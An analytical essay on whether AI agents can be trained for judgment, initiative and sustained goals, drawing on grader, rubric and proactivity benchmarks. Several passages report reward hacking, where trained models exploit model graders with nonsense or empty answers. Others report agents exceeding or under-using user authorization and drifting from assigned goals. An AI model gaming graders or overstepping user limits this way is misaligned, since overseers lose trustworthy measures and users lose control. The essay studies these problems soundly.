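In the same interview, Karpathy described a training run with a language model as the judge, in which the model being trained suddenly appeared to solve every math problem. When the researchers read the solutions, they found sensible openings followed by nonsense syllables, and the judge had given them full marks. Developers can add such solutions to the judge's own training with a score of zero, but Karpathy thought the new judge would have other weaknesses that nobody had found yet.

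*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of these weaknesses in graders that only had to compare an answer with a known correct one, which should be easy. Several often accepted an answer consisting of only a colon, or of a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers noticed this when a model in training stopped solving anything and produced only short openings like these. They then trained a new grader on thousands of such empty answers, and it rejected nearly all of them. This is encouraging for known tricks, but it doesn't address Karpathy's point about unknown ones.

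DeepSeek was similarly cautious with graders that score general quality. It reported in Nature (2025) that one stage of R1's training used them in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them. That compromise is practical for making a chatbot more pleasant, but it wouldn't be enough for teaching an agent to run a sales campaign, where judgment would have to improve throughout training.

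DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, is better evidence that graders can work. A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so a grader has to read the argument. DeepSeek trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored. This grader could give the right score while reporting errors that weren't in the proof, so DeepSeek added a second grader to check whether the reported errors were real. DeepSeek then used this system to train a model to write proofs. That model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard university competition.

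Proofs are a favorable case because mathematicians mostly agree on whether a proof is right and can point to the line where it fails. Two good sales managers may disagree about a plan and have no comparable way to settle it. The result still shows that reinforcement learning can improve performance on a task that has no automatic check, provided the grader reads carefully enough.

Recent products show signs of the opposite outcome. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not match the user's intent. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement. If he is right, the work would need more human direction even though the model had become more intelligent, because a manager who delegates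 to it would have to spend more time spelling out her request and checking the result.

### Writing the experts' standards down

A grader that has to give one overall mark can be swayed by length, confidence or polish. To prevent this, a company can have experts write a rubric, which is a list of specific criteria with points attached. For a sales email to a hospital, a rubric might award points for naming the hospital's actual problem and deduct them for promising a feature that doesn't exist. The grading model then checks each criterion separately and adds up the points.

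The largest public example is HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025. 262 physicians helped write its grading criteria for 5,000 realistic health conversations. Such criteria can also serve as a reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each training question its own rubric, and its best method scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training with a single overall mark.

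The result shows that training with rubrics can teach a model to meet standards that experts have written down. But HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, as the training did, so the gain might be smaller if the measure were patients' later health. Rubrics are also expensive to write. Companies can have language models draft them, but then the rubrics are limited by the drafting model's judgment.

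A rubric also fixes in advance what matters. The employee in the hospital example did her most valuable work when she realized that the product should address the cost of temporary staff. No rubric for a scheduling pitch would have included that, and a strict grader might have marked her down for going off topic. An agent trained on rubrics could become very good at work whose standards experts can list, but gain little of the judgment needed to notice when the list is wrong.

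### Rewarding progress along the way

A company could reward the agent at intermediate steps, such as getting a reply, arranging a demonstration and passing the security review, instead of waiting for the contract. Each attempt would then produce many scores, which the training software could use to identify which part of the month went well.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found that grading each step of a solution helps in mathematics. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a grader on them. They had a language model write many solutions to each problem, and the grader chose one of the finished solutions. It chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on whether the final answer was correct. They didn't use the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions.

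DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards for R1 and gave them up. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge automatically whether a step was correct. Human labeling didn't scale, and a model that graded steps was open to the same exploitation as one that graded whole answers. In sales work, an agent rewarded for replies might also learn to write emails that provoke any reply, including an angry one.

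A known method avoids that danger in principle. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards leave the best strategy unchanged if each one equals the change in some estimate of how promising the situation is. For example, the estimate could be the probability of winning the contract. It starts at 10%, rises to 15% when the head of nursing replies, and ends at 100% if the hospital signs or 0% if it refuses. The agent earns 5 points for the reply. Over the whole sale, its extra rewards add up to the final estimate minus the starting one, which is 90 points if the hospital signs and −10 if it refuses. An agent that provoked useless replies would lose the points it earned for them when the hospital refused.

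A poor estimate doesn't change which strategy is best, although it will slow learning down. But someone has to supply the estimate, and knowing how much a lukewarm reply changes the odds of a sale is the judgment the training was meant to produce. The guarantee that the best strategy stays the same also depends on the real outcome arriving at the end. If the company stops each attempt after a week and rewards the agent on the estimate alone, the agent has a reason to make situations look promising.

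### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

Companies would need far fewer graders if practice on code and mathematics also improved judgment elsewhere. This is plausible because an agent that learns to doubt its first answer, look for missing information and try a different approach could use the same habits on a sales plan.

Huan, Li and colleagues tested for this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They compared more than 20 openly available models and found that most of those with strong math results hadn't gained much in other areas. To find out why, they trained the same base model on math alone by two methods. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other domains, whereas training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse in them. However, the tests in those domains mostly had definite answers, as in science questions,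 coding and following instructions, so the results don't show whether the model would make better choices where experts disagree.

In work closer to ordinary jobs, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. In the 2025 follow-up to its time horizon study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 software tasks, but none of its work was fit to add to the project without changes. Typically, documentation was missing and the agent had written too few tests of its own. An experienced programmer would know to supply both, but the automatic tests didn't check for them.

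Newer models haven't closed this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. The six included the top two models on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores. Strong scores on the usual benchmarks therefore don't guarantee acceptable work for a particular employer. But the employee standard is demanding, and a model could fall short of it and still save people a good deal of time.

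Judgment also matters on some tasks that a program can score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can check the result with a clock, but the contestants have to decide which ideas are worth trying. Two of the most active human contributors told METR they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimized record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped training up by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. He praised one clever optimization from GPT-5.5.

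So the models could produce respectable ideas, and timing the results could show which ones worked. They were less good at coming up with new ideas worth testing. Training on the final time might improve that ability too, since better choices lead to faster times, but only if the model makes enough attempts in which a good choice shortens the time.

### METR's two judgment tasks

METR tested judgment more directly in its November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, the update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments.

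Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgment because a clear, detailed design can still be useless. It might measure something nobody needs to know, or contain a shortcut that lets a model score well without the skill being tested. A program can check that the evaluation runs, but only someone who understands the field can judge whether the results would be worth having.

Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks a competent proposal and "useful" means one that METR would want to run, but the summary doesn't define either term. It also doesn't report how many designs the researchers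 scored or what scores they gave. By either measure, the best models were still not reliably producing evaluations that METR wanted. The labels do indicate that models improved over the year, but not by how much.

The models were worse than humans at rating philosophical arguments, though the press account again gave no scores. The task probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. METR (2026) made it one of the five tasks in its evaluation of Opus 5.5 before the model's release that September. Philosophers often disagree about arguments, so a fair comparison would test whether a model matches expert ratings as closely as one expert matches the others. Otherwise, a model could look weak merely because the experts disagree.

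This result matters beyond philosophy because model graders have to rate arguments. If a company used a grader that rates arguments worse than people do, the model it trained could learn to write arguments that the grader rates highly but experts find unconvincing. Improvement on this task would be an early sign that companies could train judgment at scale, and it might appear before agents showed better judgment in their work.

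These abilities are slow to measure for the same reason they are slow to train. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release. In that time a program can score hundreds of coding attempts, but each evaluation design needs a researcher's attention. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### A lasting gap or a lag

The weak results on judgment tasks could reflect a lasting gap if graders are only as good as the judgment that went into them and real outcomes arrive too slowly to train on. Each improvement in checkable work would then leave judgment further behind. The results could also reflect a lag, in which case companies trained first on what was easy to score, and judgment will improve in the same way once there are better graders and rubrics for it.

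OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks are among the few that track a mix of real work over time. Employees chose the tasks because they needed them done, not because a program could score them. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. The figures don't measure judgment separately from other skills.

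We can turn these rates into rough time horizons by treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two resulting points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 min | 2 h 21 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 17 min |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's new suite. The implied 80% horizon hardly moves. The difference therefore looks like a lag at the 50% level, but like a lasting gap at the 80% level, which is closer to what a manager can hand over without much checking. Naam uses the 80% level when he argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work grows every month, and his estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI is close to the 17 minutes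 here.

The 80% figures deserve less confidence, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Employees may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Checkability doesn't explain all the variation between tasks. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, even though monitoring calls for some judgment and code is the standard example of checkable work. Knowledge of OpenAI's own systems may matter more than whether a program could score the result.

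Better data would come from testing each new model on both checkable tasks and judgment tasks. Experts would score the judgment tasks without knowing whether a person or a model did the work. They would also rescore some old work each time, because seeing better AI work may raise their standards and hide an improvement. Researchers could then measure how many months later models reach a given level of human performance on judgment tasks than on checkable ones. A steady or shrinking delay would support the lag reading, while a delay that grew with each release would support the lasting gap.

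A training experiment could separate the two more quickly. A company could use graders and rubrics to train a model on some kinds of judgment, such as designing evaluations and reviewing papers, and then test it on a different kind, such as choosing which customers to approach. If the model improved only on the kinds it had practiced, companies would have to build new training for every job. If it also improved on the untrained kind, one round of training could help with work that nobody has written a rubric for.

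When only later events can show whether a choice was good, companies could start by training a model on past decisions whose outcomes they already know. The scheduling company could give the model every lukewarm reply from its past sales, with the later correspondence removed, and ask which hospitals went on to sign. A program could score the forecasts immediately. This would teach the model to read replies, but the records cover only the approaches that salespeople tried, so they can't show what would have happened if someone had written to the head of finance instead.

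Current evidence better supports the lag reading for work whose quality an expert can recognize by reading it. Models have already learned to write proofs through training with graders, and their evaluation design improved within a year from clearly below METR's bar to around it. There is much less evidence about choices like which hospital to approach first, which even a good expert can't judge until the outcome is known.

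## Finding the right thing to do without being told

In every test described so far, somebody has already chosen the task. Initiative comes before that, as when the employee in the hospital example noticed the cost of temporary staff. Researchers call this proactivity and have recently built several benchmarks to measure it.

### Finding a problem in a worker's files

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a benchmark that divides initiative into three steps. A model has to search a worker's files for signs of trouble, identify the problem, and choose an action that resolves it.

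Each of the 1,000 test cases starts from a real LinkedIn profile, around which a language model invented a workplace. A case contains about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, or roughly 80,000 words. A few of them together reveal a single problem, such as missing documentation, and the rest concern ordinary work. The model being tested also gets a list of about 25 possible actions, exactly one of which resolves the problem. For missing documentation, the right action might be to remind the colleague who was supposed to provide it, while complaining to management or rewriting the document would be plausible mistakes. The model must also fill in the details of the action, such as who should receive the reminder.

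GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best end-to-end score, 40%. This average includes half marks for actions with most of the critical details, so the models may have fully resolved less than 40% of the problems.

The models had most of their difficulty before choosing an action. GPT-5 found 59% of the relevant documents and Opus 4.1 found 41%. When the models misidentified a problem, they had the root cause wrong about three quarters of the time, and they often blamed the wrong person. When a model identified the problem but failed to resolve it, it had picked the wrong action in only about 10% of cases. Usually it picked the right action but left out or misstated a critical detail. GPT-4.1-mini identified problems as well as GPT-5 did despite finding only 20% of the relevant documents, but it scored half as high at resolving them. Resolving a problem takes details, such as the name and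 deadline for a reminder, that a model can't get from a good guess about what is wrong.

Pasternak and colleagues also tested three agent harnesses that searched the files with tools instead of loading everything into the model at once. None scored above 11%, even though their model, GPT-5-mini, did about as well as GPT-5 when it could read all the files. This is probably because a search tool needs a query, and an agent that hasn't identified the problem has no basis for choosing one. The result matters for real companies because their records are far too long for a model to read at once.

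Three people with math or computer science degrees attempted shortened cases of about 1,000 tokens, without the irrelevant documents. They averaged 71% at identifying the problem and 67% at resolving it. These scores aren't comparable to the models', because the models had to read about 100 times as much text.

The 40% result is also a year old, and newer models may well do better. But PROBE is easier than a real job in that every case contains a problem. An employee reading her company's email has to decide whether anything is wrong, and on most days she should leave things alone.

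### When to step in, and how far to go

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a test released in September 2026 that includes such decisions. In each of its ten scenarios, an agent serves a simulated user for seven to ten simulated days, and its earlier actions affect what happens later. Sometimes the right choice is to do nothing because the problem has already gone away.

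In the shopping scenario, a user named Jordan asks on Monday whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent answers, notices that Jordan also needs a £10 cable to connect it to a laptop, and arranges to check the stock on Tuesday. On Tuesday, Jordan has 20 minutes free, which isn't enough for both a 10-minute review of the purchase and a 20-minute discussion of the warranty. Orders close at noon, but Jordan has 30 days to add the warranty, so the agent should raise the purchase now and put off the warranty. On Sunday, the price drops to £135. If Jordan bought the monitor, the agent should prepare a claim for the £15 difference.

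Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the agent do without approval. One version of Jordan wants to approve the order, and another is happy for the agent to spend the £160 without asking.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and three harnesses: OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. They switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main tests. The table shows selected results. The timing column counts runs in which the agent both attended to the urgent task and explicitly postponed the other one.

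| Model and harness | Useful work (0–100) | Correct timing | Went as far as the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 56.7 | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 7% | 47% |

The timing scores understate how well the agents set priorities. Across all combinations, agents chose the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%, and they got no credit for postponing it without saying so. Some of the weakness comes from the harness, since Opus 5 did much better on timing in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. Engineers could therefore improve timing without a better model.

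The last column barely varies, and more thinking didn't help much. When GPT-5.6 Sol used its highest reasoning effort in Codex, its score for useful work rose from 50 to 59, but the share of tasks in which it went as far as the user wanted rose only from 51% to 54%. Agents often did less than the user had authorized. When the user had approved an action in advance, agents made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46%. An agent that asks again for permission it already has takes up the user's time, just as an employee who is allowed to offer hospitals a discount takes up her manager's time if she comes back for approval on each one.

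Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to read scenarios and judge the agent from the user's position. Participants accepted help that competed with their current work only 27% of the time, even when it was correct, but accepted help the agent had prepared overnight 98% of the time, even when they would have to correct it in the morning. The participants were students and professionals familiar with AI, and they were responding to written logs, so people might react differently to an agent that handled their own calendar. Still, the large difference suggests that the same help can be welcome or annoying depending on when it arrives.

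Language models' ratings of the agents' trustworthiness correlated strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) but only weakly with whether the agent had respected the user's limits (0.23). Participants, by contrast, lost trust sharply after a single overstep, even when the outcome was correct. A company that trained agents on such ratings could end up with agents that do excellent work without authorization.

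### The questions agents don't ask

An agent can't respect a preference it doesn't know about, and people leave most of their preferences unsaid. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would ask. Each of the 20 simulated users has 11 to 19 standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, and doesn't normally mention them unless the agent asks. The agent first helps the user with about 28 everyday tasks and can ask any question. The user then goes offline, and the agent must handle new tasks that each depend on one of these preferences, such as answering an invitation to a crowded event.

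The eight models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, got 15.0% to 23.7% of these later tasks right. When Wu and colleagues told them the relevant preference, they got 82.5% to 96.7% right. The models had failed mostly because they hadn't found out the preference, not because they couldn't act on it.

The scores without the preference are low partly because Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that an uninformed agent would tend to get wrong. The agents' gains from asking are more informative. When told they could ask about lasting preferences, most agents hardly did. GPT-5.4 asked roughly once per hundred sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in most sessions and gained the most, with its score rising from 20.1% to 32.0%.

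The agents asked such questions too rarely when left alone, and requiring more of them produced few useful ones. When Wu and colleagues then required one per session, seven of the eight models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions uncovered a preference that mattered later. Opus 4.7 had done better when it could choose when to ask. It asked about once every seven sessions, and 22% of its questions uncovered something useful.

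A new human assistant would probably miss many of these preferences too, since the everyday tasks contain few clues to them. The test also reveals at most one preference per question, whereas an assistant could ask a real person, "Is there anything I should always turn down for you?" and learn several at once.

### Horvitz's rule for acting unasked

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out when a program should act on a guess about what its user wants. He and his colleagues at Microsoft Research had built LookOut, which read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

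Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants the help. Let p be the probability that the user wants it. The benefit is how much better acting is than not acting if the user does want the help, and the harm is how much worse acting is if the user doesn't. Acting has the higher expected value when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

which rearranges to

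p > harm / (harm + benefit)

Suppose an agent selling the scheduling software is deciding whether to offer a hospital a lower price without being told to. If its manager would want this, the benefit is 10. If not, the harm is 40, because the company can't easily withdraw the offer. The threshold is 40 / (40 + 10), or 0.8, so the agent should send the offer only if it is more than 80% sure that its manager would want it to.

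The agent could instead draft the offer and leave it for the manager to read. The benefit might fall to 8 because she still has to send it, but the harm falls to perhaps 2, for the time spent reading a draft she doesn't want. The threshold is now 0.2. An agent can therefore prepare work on a weak guess even when it would need to be nearly certain before acting on the same idea. This fits the human study, in which people welcomed imperfect work done overnight.

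We can value asking in the same way. If a question takes 1 unit of the manager's attention and the agent sends the offer only when she says yes, asking is worth 10p − 1. That is better than doing nothing when p is above 10% and better than sending the offer unasked when p is below 97.5%, so with these numbers the agent should nearly always ask. This assumes the manager answers correctly and in time. If she is away for two days and the purchasing committee decides tomorrow, the agent may have to rely on its guess.

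The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when it estimates a 90% chance that the manager wants help, she does want it about 90% of the time. The agent also needs to know enough about her to judge which offers she would want. For example, if she would want 60 out of 100 possible offers, the agent needs to judge which 60 those are.

- An overconfident agent acts on all 100. It gains 600 from the wanted offers and loses 1,600 on the others, for a net loss of 1,000.
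- An agent that knows only the overall rate estimates 60% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, never acts, and gains nothing.
- An agent that knows the manager well picks out 50 opportunities in which she would want 45 of the offers. It gains 450 and loses 200, for a net gain of 250.

More drive would make the overconfident agent's results worse. If it found 200 similar opportunities instead of 100, it would lose 2,000. Drive alone is therefore a poor measure of initiative in both software and people.

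The results from Wu and colleagues suggest how much knowing the user can help an agent. If a right action gains 10 and a wrong one loses 40, an agent has to be right 80% of the time to be worth using. On the later tasks in their study, all eight models reached that rate when they knew the relevant preference, and none came close without it.

Harm is the hardest term to estimate because it includes the loss of future trust. In the study by Oh and colleagues, participants' average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected their wishes overstepped, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent that had been overstepping began to respect them. An agent that counts only the immediate harm of a mistake will set its threshold for acting too low.

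### Problems nobody has put on the list

LookOut only had to decide whether the user wanted to schedule something. An agent can't apply Horvitz's rule to a goal that neither it nor the user has thought of, because the agent has no probability to put into the formula.

*Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) argues that most work on proactive AI has this limitation. The systems it surveys choose actions within a task that somebody has already defined, and almost none check whether the definition leaves something out. An agent asked to improve a scheduling pitch might accurately estimate which hospital would like a demonstration, but miss the possibility that the company should be selling a way to spend less on temporary staff.

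This is a fair description of the benchmarks. PROBE, for example, includes a planted problem and a list of remedies. But the survey covers how researchers have set up their systems, not what language models could do in a different setup. If you ask a current model whether a company is solving the wrong problem, it will readily suggest several others. Those suggestions may not be any good, though. METR found that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

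Kaur and colleagues also want limits on this kind of initiative. They borrow a model from research on organizations, in which a job has a core of fixed duties, a zone around it where people can experiment because they can correct their mistakes, and an outer boundary beyond which initiative becomes overreach. An agent at the scheduling company might reasonably try a new pitch, but it shouldn't experiment with how the software calculates nurses' legal rest breaks. In Horvitz's terms, a wrong rest break does much more harm than an unwanted pitch, so the agent needs to be much more certain before it changes the rest-break calculation.

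### Whether somebody has to want something

Some people think humans will still have to find the goals however good agents become, because a goal needs somebody who wants it. Joan Westenberg, an essayist who writes about technology, makes this case by distinguishing agents from principals, the people they act for. She expects software to do nearly all the work, leaving the principal to want an outcome, choose what to sacrifice for it, judge the result and take the blame. In her view, agents are excellent at getting people where they want to be but can't tell them what to care about.

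Judging is a skill, and blame depends on what other people accept. The distinctive part of her argument is that high agency requires a goal somebody wants, and because AI agents don't want anything, the goal has to come from a person.

Even if we accept all of this, it doesn't tell us how much of the goal has to come from a person. The founders of the scheduling company want hospitals to use their software. Their new employee may care only about having a salary and an interesting job. She can still work out that she needs to know why hospitals say no, that she can learn this from their complaints, and that the complaints point to the cost of temporary staff. Each step gives her a subgoal, which is worth pursuing because it serves the goal above it. She can find these subgoals without being told and without needing a new desire for each one.

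An agent could do the same by repeatedly asking what stands between the present situation and the goal it was given. Westenberg grants that agents are good at working toward a given goal, and that work includes spotting obstacles nobody mentioned. So her argument shows that a person has to supply a top-level goal, but not that people have to keep supplying new ones every week.

The subgoal reply is weaker for people who start without an assignment. Nobody told Wilbur Wright to build an airplane, and he didn't derive the idea from an employer's strategy. To put an agent in his position, we would have to give it a goal as broad as "do something worthwhile", and it isn't obvious that the agent could do much with that.

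### How vague a goal can be

Westenberg thinks agents do badly even in much less extreme cases. She counts signing three financial-technology clients by March as a want, but not "Grow the business". She warns that someone who gives an agent a vague instruction gets ten times as much noise and then has to read it all.

She may well be right about current agents, but her claim is about their skill. Turning "grow the business" into a goal of three clients by March is ordinary management work. A good manager would look at which customers stay, check how many new ones the company could support, and ask the founders what they would refuse to do. We wouldn't call an employee high-agency if she just asked for a more specific instruction. An agent that can't do this work lacks judgment or information about the founders, and it could acquire both without wanting anything.

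Bad suggestions take time to review, though. Suppose an agent suggests 200 new projects in a month, five of them good, and a founder spends ten minutes reading each proposal. She spends 33 hours, or almost seven hours per good project. With an employee who suggests four projects, two of them good, she spends 20 minutes per good project. If the agent first cut its list to ten and kept four of the good ones, she would spend 25 minutes per good project, close to the employee's figure. The agent's ability to reject its own bad ideas therefore matters more than its ability to produce new ones, and rejecting them takes the kind of judgment that companies find hard to train.

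Westenberg also predicts that a machine asked what to work on will return the average of what everyone in your position has done. That is plausible for an agent that has only its training to go on. But an agent that has read a company's records of lost sales has information that other companies don't, and its advice could reflect that.

A company could test this by giving agents and experienced employees the same records and the same vague goal, then asking the founders to rate the proposed projects without knowing who wrote them. It would count how many projects the founders adopted per hour of reading, and check a year later how those projects had turned out. If agents matched employees, vagueness would no longer be a reason to think that people must set the goals.

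### Choosing between worthwhile ends

Sometimes a founder has several clear goals and can't pursue them all. Suppose the scheduling company can sell to private hospital groups, which would bring in £2 million and improve the schedules of 3,000 nurses, or to small public hospitals, which would bring in £800,000 and help 9,000 nurses. An agent might estimate these figures better than any employee, but somebody still has to decide whether helping 6,000 more nurses is worth giving up £1.2 million in revenue, or £200 per additional nurse.

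The agent may be able to predict the decision. If the founders have repeatedly given up more than £200 for each extra nurse they helped, they will probably choose the public hospitals. The agent can treat this prediction like any other guess about what people want, and decide whether to act or ask based on how sure it is and how bad a mistake would be.

An agent can't predict what the founders want if they have never thought about the question. They have no settled preference for it to discover, and its recommendation may shape the one they form. Westenberg similarly worries that people who ask a machine each morning what to work on will gradually stop deciding for themselves, though she offers no data. That possibility makes the founders' approval rate an unreliable measure of success. If they approve 95% of an agent's proposed goals, the agent may predict their preferences very well, or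 they may have stopped thinking about the proposals. To tell the difference, they could write down their own choice before seeing the agent's.

### Turning a standing goal into action

An agent with a broad goal also has to decide when to act on it. Ferreira (2026) calls this the activation problem in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theory paper from September. Ferreira imagines a personal agent that notices three things at once: a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning should come first. But if the messages were about one of the children being taken to the hospital with an injury, they should come first, and the agent might pass the work warning to a colleague.

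In Ferreira's account, the agent holds many commitments, most of them dormant. It continually weighs what it observes against those commitments, the user's likely state and its own uncertainty. This gives each commitment a level of readiness, and the agent can act on a commitment only if that level passes a threshold that depends on the context. If several pass, the agent picks the one with the highest priority. It then chooses among the actions it is allowed to take, which include asking, waiting and deliberately doing nothing.

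This extends Horvitz's rule from one possible goal to many competing ones. It also offers a reply to Westenberg. Something matters to Ferreira's agent only in the sense that it bears on commitments the agent holds for its user, and that can be enough to decide what deserves attention. Ferreira explicitly doesn't claim that the agent feels anything.

The paper reports no experiments. It specifies the inputs and outputs of each part of the agent but leaves developers to decide how to compute the outputs. The low scores in Proactivity-Gym suggest that the hard part is computing how much something matters to a particular person. Ferreira also acknowledges that an agent can translate a broad goal into the wrong subgoals. For instance, an agent told to get a company's software used in hospitals could give it away, which would meet the stated goal but bankrupt the company.

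### Who is entitled to set the ends

Ferreira's most useful idea for the dispute about wanting is the mandate. This is an authorization that states what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. He calls an agent delegated if somebody holds a mandate over it and autonomous if nobody does, regardless of where its goals came from. An agent that thinks of a new product line is therefore still delegated if the founders can tell it to stop, while one pursuing a goal that a person once gave it is autonomous if nobody has authority over it any longer.

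An agent's ability to find the right thing to do is a separate question from its authority to do it. Researchers can test whether agents find problems that people would want solved, ask useful questions, and propose goals that the founders would adopt. So far, agents are mediocre at the parts that benchmarks cover, though better models could change that, and there is little evidence on the broader goals.

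An agent would not be entitled to decide the company's purpose, however well it scored on tests. An employee may understand the market better than the founders do, but that doesn't give her the right to turn their company into a charity. The founders could also give that authority to a mediocre agent, but doing so wouldn't improve its judgment.

If "agency stays human" means that people keep the final say over ends, people could keep it true however capable agents become. If it means that people will keep doing most of the work of finding goals, it is a forecast about ability, which the argument from wanting doesn't support. The founders could keep the sole right to set the company's purpose but spend only an hour a year doing so, while agents find and pursue every goal that serves it.

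## Holding a goal and learning over weeks of work

An agent that hears from the founders for an hour a year has to stick to their purpose for the rest of the year. It also has to remember what happened, and it should be better at the job in December than in January. This is difficult for a language model because the model itself keeps nothing from one step to the next.

### Where an agent keeps what it knows

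Suppose the agent selling scheduling software hires a contractor in March to move a hospital's staff records into the software. The contractor promises to finish on the 3rd but finishes on the 14th, so the hospital has to postpone its launch. In June a second hospital signs, and the agent needs a contractor again. Whether it avoids hiring the same contractor depends on where its knowledge of the delay is stored.

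At first, the knowledge is in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness resends this text to the model at every step. While the emails are in it, the agent can see the promise, the missed date and the excuse. Several current models accept about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would fill that in 20 working days, so the March emails would be gone from the window well before June.

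When the context window is nearly full, the harness usually has the model write a summary, which then replaces the older text. The March summary might read, "Staff records moved on March 14. Hospital live." Both statements are true, but the summary leaves out the contractor's broken promise. The agent wrote the summary to help with its next steps, and in March it had no particular reason to think the contractor's punctuality would matter again.

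The agent can also write notes to a file and reopen them later. It might record that the contractor was 11 days late. Once there are hundreds of notes, it needs a way to find the right one. Many harnesses convert each note and the agent's query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then load the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. If the agent searches for "contractor to move staff records", the contractor's own brochure may be a closer match than a note about a late hospital launch. The agent could then hire the same firm again without seeing the warning it saved.

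The last store is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any text. They normally stay fixed while customers use the model, so after 50 late contractors, the agent's default response to the next one is the same as it was to the first. By then, the hospital employee would add two weeks to every contractor's date without looking anything up. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, an August 2026 survey by Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, concludes that memory remains largely external to the model, despite many systems for storing and retrieving it.

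Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of noting the delay, an 80% chance of finding the note in June, and a 90% chance of acting on it. The warning then works about 65% of the time. If the agent also rewrites its notes every week for 12 weeks, and the warning has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, the figure falls to about 35%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed a severe case of this in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They had a model maintain a playbook of lessons while it worked through AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated phone apps. When the playbook had grown to 18,282 tokens, the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without a playbook. To prevent this, they had the model add or amend individual entries, which ordinary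 software merged into the playbook, instead of rewriting the whole file.

### Goal drift

The same process can cause goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal during long work. An agent told to get hospitals using the software might summarize this as "win hospital contracts", and a few summaries later as "send pitches to hospitals". Each version is a reasonable paraphrase of the one before. Drift can also happen while the original wording is still in the context, because language models tend to continue patterns. If the context contains 200 steps in which the agent offered discounts, another discount becomes more likely, even if the instructions at the top were to maintain the price.

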